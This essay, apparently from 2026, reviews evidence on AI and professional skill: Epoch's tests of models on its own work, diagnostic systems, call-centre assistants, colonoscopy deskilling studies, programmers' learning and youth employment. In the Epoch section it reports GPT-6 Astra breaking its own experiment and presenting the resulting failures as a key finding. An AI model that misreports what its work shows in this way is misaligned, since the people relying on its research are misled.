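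A model can also reach the right answer through weak reasoning. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, but they did poorly at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Doctors rely on such a list to choose the next test early on, when little is certain. The models included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

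### Epoch's attempt to automate its own staff

Unlike Microsoft's diagnostic cases, much professional work has no correct answer that somebody already knows, and the person doing it must also decide what is worth finding out. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested models on its own work of this kind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standard it applies to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could safely hand the task over to the model.

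Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, and none met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

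*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra capped their output so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A good research assistant would have suspected the set-up. In the Dreyfuses' terms, Astra lacked a sense of what mattered in the situation, which a competent performer has to work out and a proficient one simply sees.

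Another failure concerns tacit knowledge. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model's graphic contained too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. The designer's sense of what to leave out is the kind of know-how Head calls practice, and in this case examples were not enough to teach it to the model. Hong and colleagues found more generally that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment.

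The test is one organisation's work, and its standard is strict, since a draft that needs a single correction can still save someone a day's work. The results will also probably be out of date soon. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Together, the test and the diagnosis study suggest that current models can exercise expert judgment on a well-defined question but are less reliable at noticing that they have asked the wrong one. Neither study shows that this weakness is permanent.

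### Whose aims the model carries out

Head also claims that the intelligence in workplace software belongs to the managers who decided what it should do. This claim does not depend on how the software acquired its skill. MAI-DxO is a useful test of it because the system's designers published their choices. One of the five doctors it simulates, "Dr. Stewardship", vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much. Microsoft's team, not the underlying model, wrote this role with advice from physicians.

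The settings in the table above involve a similar choice. Moving from the economical setting to the most accurate one raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and cost another $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Medical skill cannot determine whether that is worth paying. A hospital and an insurer might use the same model but choose different settings. In the 1990s an insurer needed case managers to overrule a doctor's request for a test. With a system like this, it could set the model not to recommend the test, and the doctor might never learn that anyone had considered it. Microsoft reports no such use, but Head's account of managed care gives a reason to watch for it.

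The same holds for software that directs staff. Skidelsky describes a *Time* journalist's call from "Samantha West", who was selling health insurance and insisted she was human. The voice was a set of recorded messages, and the insurance brokers behind the program had decided in advance everything it could say. Nobody writes a language model's individual sentences, but the company still writes its instructions.

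Suppose the internet provider replaces its four-rule script with a language model that monitors calls, prompts agents on what to say and scores them afterwards. The provider instructs it to keep calls under six minutes, mention the premium package and mark down agents who ignore its suggestions. When the customer rings about the rain, the model suggests checking the outdoor cable. The customer gets much better help than the script could have given, but the agent has no more freedom than before, and may have less, because the model makes suggestions on every call. The new system would overcome Head's objection to the script as a store of knowledge, but not his objection to it as a means of control.

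His formula needs some adjustment, because a language model can also have tendencies that no manager chose. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If the provider's model had the same bias, it might give higher marks to agents who sounded like it, although nobody at the company wanted that. Pentland's badges had a milder version of this problem, since they relied on patterns drawn from data. Managers would still be responsible for using the scores, but Head could no longer say that the scores simply expressed the managers' ideas about how staff should behave.

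This also makes the scores harder to challenge. The Dreyfuses complain that a court would ridicule a ballistics expert who said only that he had seen thousands of bullets and was certain about this one. They want such experts to be judged on their past record, and by that standard a model with a good record would deserve some trust too. But unlike a witness, who faces cross-examination and can lose his reputation, a model has nothing to lose, so a person or company has to answer for its decisions. An employee with a poor Network Efficiency Index can at least ask why a meeting of six doesn't count. If the score came from a language model, the employee can ask the model for reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced the score.

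## Whether people who work with language models gain or lose skill

Head used call centres to show how software takes the skill out of a job, and economists have since studied a language model in similar work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by online chat. They worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells software to small American businesses. A chat took about 40 minutes, largely spent working out what had gone wrong.

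People use "deskilling" for at least three things that could happen to such an agent. The agent might do the job worse with the new tool, become less able to do it without the tool, or lose pay and the freedom to decide how to work. One can happen without the others. An agent could solve more problems with an AI assistant but forget how to diagnose a fault alone, and still earn the same wage. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured performance with the tool thoroughly and ability without it only roughly, and they had no data on individual pay.

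### An assistant for support agents

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developers trained the model further on the company's past chats, labelled by how each had turned out, and gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and the agent could edit or ignore them. On average, agents adopted 38 percent of the suggestions.

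Only two people were available to train agents on the system, so members of the same team started using it in different months, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The researchers could therefore compare the change in agents' output after they got access with the change over the same period among agents still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which could have inflated the measured effects if they picked their strongest agents. When the researchers used each team's start date instead of each agent's, they found similar or larger effects.

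With the assistant, agents solved 0.30 more problems an hour than the earlier average of 1.97, a gain of 15 percent. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

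So the assistant did part of what Hammer and Champy had promised expert systems would do. It also took know-how from the best workers and passed it to everybody else, a practice Taylor would have recognised. The best agents followed its suggestions more and more, even though their own work got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if those agents contribute fewer original answers, later versions of the system may handle new problems less well.

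These gains may not carry over to every call centre. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' exchanges with customers but did not help agents solve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers.

Agents seem to have learned from the assistant rather than simply come to depend on it. It sometimes went down for a few minutes or hours, which let the researchers measure how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents finished chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they had ever used the assistant. The improvement was larger for agents who had used it for three months than for those who had used it for one, and agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no improvement.

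It is a rough measure of learning, though. Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The researchers also knew only how long each of these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and a fast answer can be wrong. Because the researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance, the result is weak evidence about agents who had the assistant from their first day.

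Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's take-home pay. Faster agents may therefore have earned more, unless the company raised the targets. Head's argument depends on companies raising targets in this way, and the study cannot show whether this one did.

The agents kept the final say over every reply, but only because the company set the system up that way. Newer agents became less likely to quit, and customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. These results don't measure how much discretion the agents had, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the assistant made the job more degrading.

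### Endoscopists without their software

Two studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, tested for lost skill more directly by measuring how well doctors did without a tool they had been using. In both studies, the tool was image-recognition software that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen, not a language model, so the results are relevant to the general question of what happens when a machine helps an expert notice things.

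Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (about 28%) and 145 of 648 after (about 22%). Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from about two to about ten percentage points.

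If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed growths in six of every hundred patients that they would previously have found. But nobody assigned patients to the groups at random. Once a centre has the software, the patients whom doctors examine without it may not be typical, and the season or the doctors' workload may also have changed. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment doesn't account for many other differences. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and he guessed that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

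A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without the software, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
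|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9 to 39.5 percent was statistically significant. As in customer support, the tool helped beginners while they had it and did little for experts. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five found them more often, and two about as often.

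The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different moments. The Polish doctors were still using the software in some examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. A loss that fades is more likely to come from a habit of waiting for the machine to point things out than from lost knowledge. This would only partly reassure a hospital, since software tends to fail while people are using it regularly, before any loss has had time to fade.

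The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Doctors judged the size of polyps by eye, and some of the less experienced ones did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14). For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp at the end were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. A small lasting loss of skill is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely, though the two studies counted slightly different growths.

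### Explanations and finished answers

The Polish doctors knew their job before the software arrived, but someone who is still learning may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether this happens in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

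The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished the second task and four people in the other group ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

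Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed the coding over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
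| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI. Those who kept asking for repairs were the slowest and learned the least. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers already. The random assignment supports the conclusion that access to AI caused the average loss, but not that the way people used it caused the differences between rows of the table.

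The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment did not measure what they would have known a month later. Shen and Tamkin had also told them to work as fast as they could. This instruction is common at work, and it may have encouraged them to hand the task to the AI instead of asking it for an explanation. If so, whether staff learn from AI would depend partly on the targets their employer sets.

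Studies of students point the same way, with plenty of exceptions. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed them for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for showing cause and effect. They were right to be strict. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in 39 broader summaries of research on AI in education, all of which had reached favourable conclusions.

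Walker and colleagues distinguish using AI to support learning, for example by asking it to explain something, from using it to produce the work. Students seem to learn more from the first use, although neither helps consistently. In one of the trials they describe, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay, either with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterward and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay wrote better essays at the time, but not when they later wrote without AI. This last comparison was exploratory, and here too the students had chosen how to use AI.

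Holding back the answer does not always make an AI tutor more effective. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation did better afterwards than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. An earlier study of Turkish high school students had found that a tutor giving hints worked better than an ordinary chatbot, but those hints drew on guidance from teachers, which may have mattered more than delaying the answer.

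Handing work over can also affect people other than the worker. In another Turkish study, secondary school teachers got an AI tool for a wide range of tasks and used it mostly to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with little revision. Their students' motivation fell. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they dropped among students whose teachers were already below average. In customer support, by contrast, the weakest workers had gained the most. One difference is that a support agent soon finds out from the customer whether a suggestion worked, while a teacher may not learn for weeks that a worksheet was poor.

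That may also explain why the support agents apparently learned from an assistant that gave them finished replies. They had to use each reply in a live conversation and deal with the customer's response. They may also have learned less than it seems. The outages showed that agents had become quicker, while Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether programmers understood what they had done. An agent could learn good opening questions from the assistant without understanding the software any better.

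### Jobs and pay for junior workers

None of these experiments can show what employers do once beginners become more productive. If each agent solves 15 percent more problems and the number of problems stays the same, a company needs 13 percent fewer agents. It might instead hire more beginners, since they are now worth more to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities but could not observe either.

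The most detailed American evidence comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In August 2025, the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the paper with data to June 2026 and now emphasise a simpler measure. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the number of workers of that age had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the rest. Relative to the rest, employment in the more exposed occupations had therefore fallen by about 19 percent, compared with 15 percent in July 2025 on the same measure.

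Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Companies have been hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but young workers in those occupations have not been leaving their jobs at a higher rate. Base pay has hardly changed, which does not fit Head's sequence well, because he expected employers to keep the workers and weaken their earning power. But base pay excludes bonuses, and the pay figures leave out people who never get hired.

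The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, judging by a classification of requests to Anthropic's Claude. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment has been flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, although more recent data on Claude's use make the benefit for these occupations less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found faster employment growth for experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge. Head would probably have liked their possible explanation, that AI replaces what graduates learn from textbooks more easily than what experienced workers learn on the job.

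Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs are often graduate jobs, so a general slump in graduate hiring would look much the same. In firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to about 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. The researchers reply that education may be the route by which AI has its effect, since language models are good at what colleges teach. That is possible, but the adjusted figures are equally consistent with a slump in graduate hiring for other reasons.

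The timing of the decline is also disputed, because employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. According to the paper, the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022, so the decline since then is new. Rising interest rates are a weaker explanation, because allowing for them alone barely changes the result and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

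The pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. But a 2026 study by Tucker found a consistent pattern in government administrative records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive, not causal. The evidence that young people are struggling to enter these occupations is much stronger than the evidence that AI is the cause.

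A long fall in hiring, whatever its cause, could reduce skill in a way that Head's account of scripted work leaves out. If people develop skill through practice on the job, graduates who are not hired will miss that practice. Employers could then run short of experienced people in ten or fifteen years, even though the experienced people they have now are doing well. This is only a prediction for now, because the payroll records don't measure skill.
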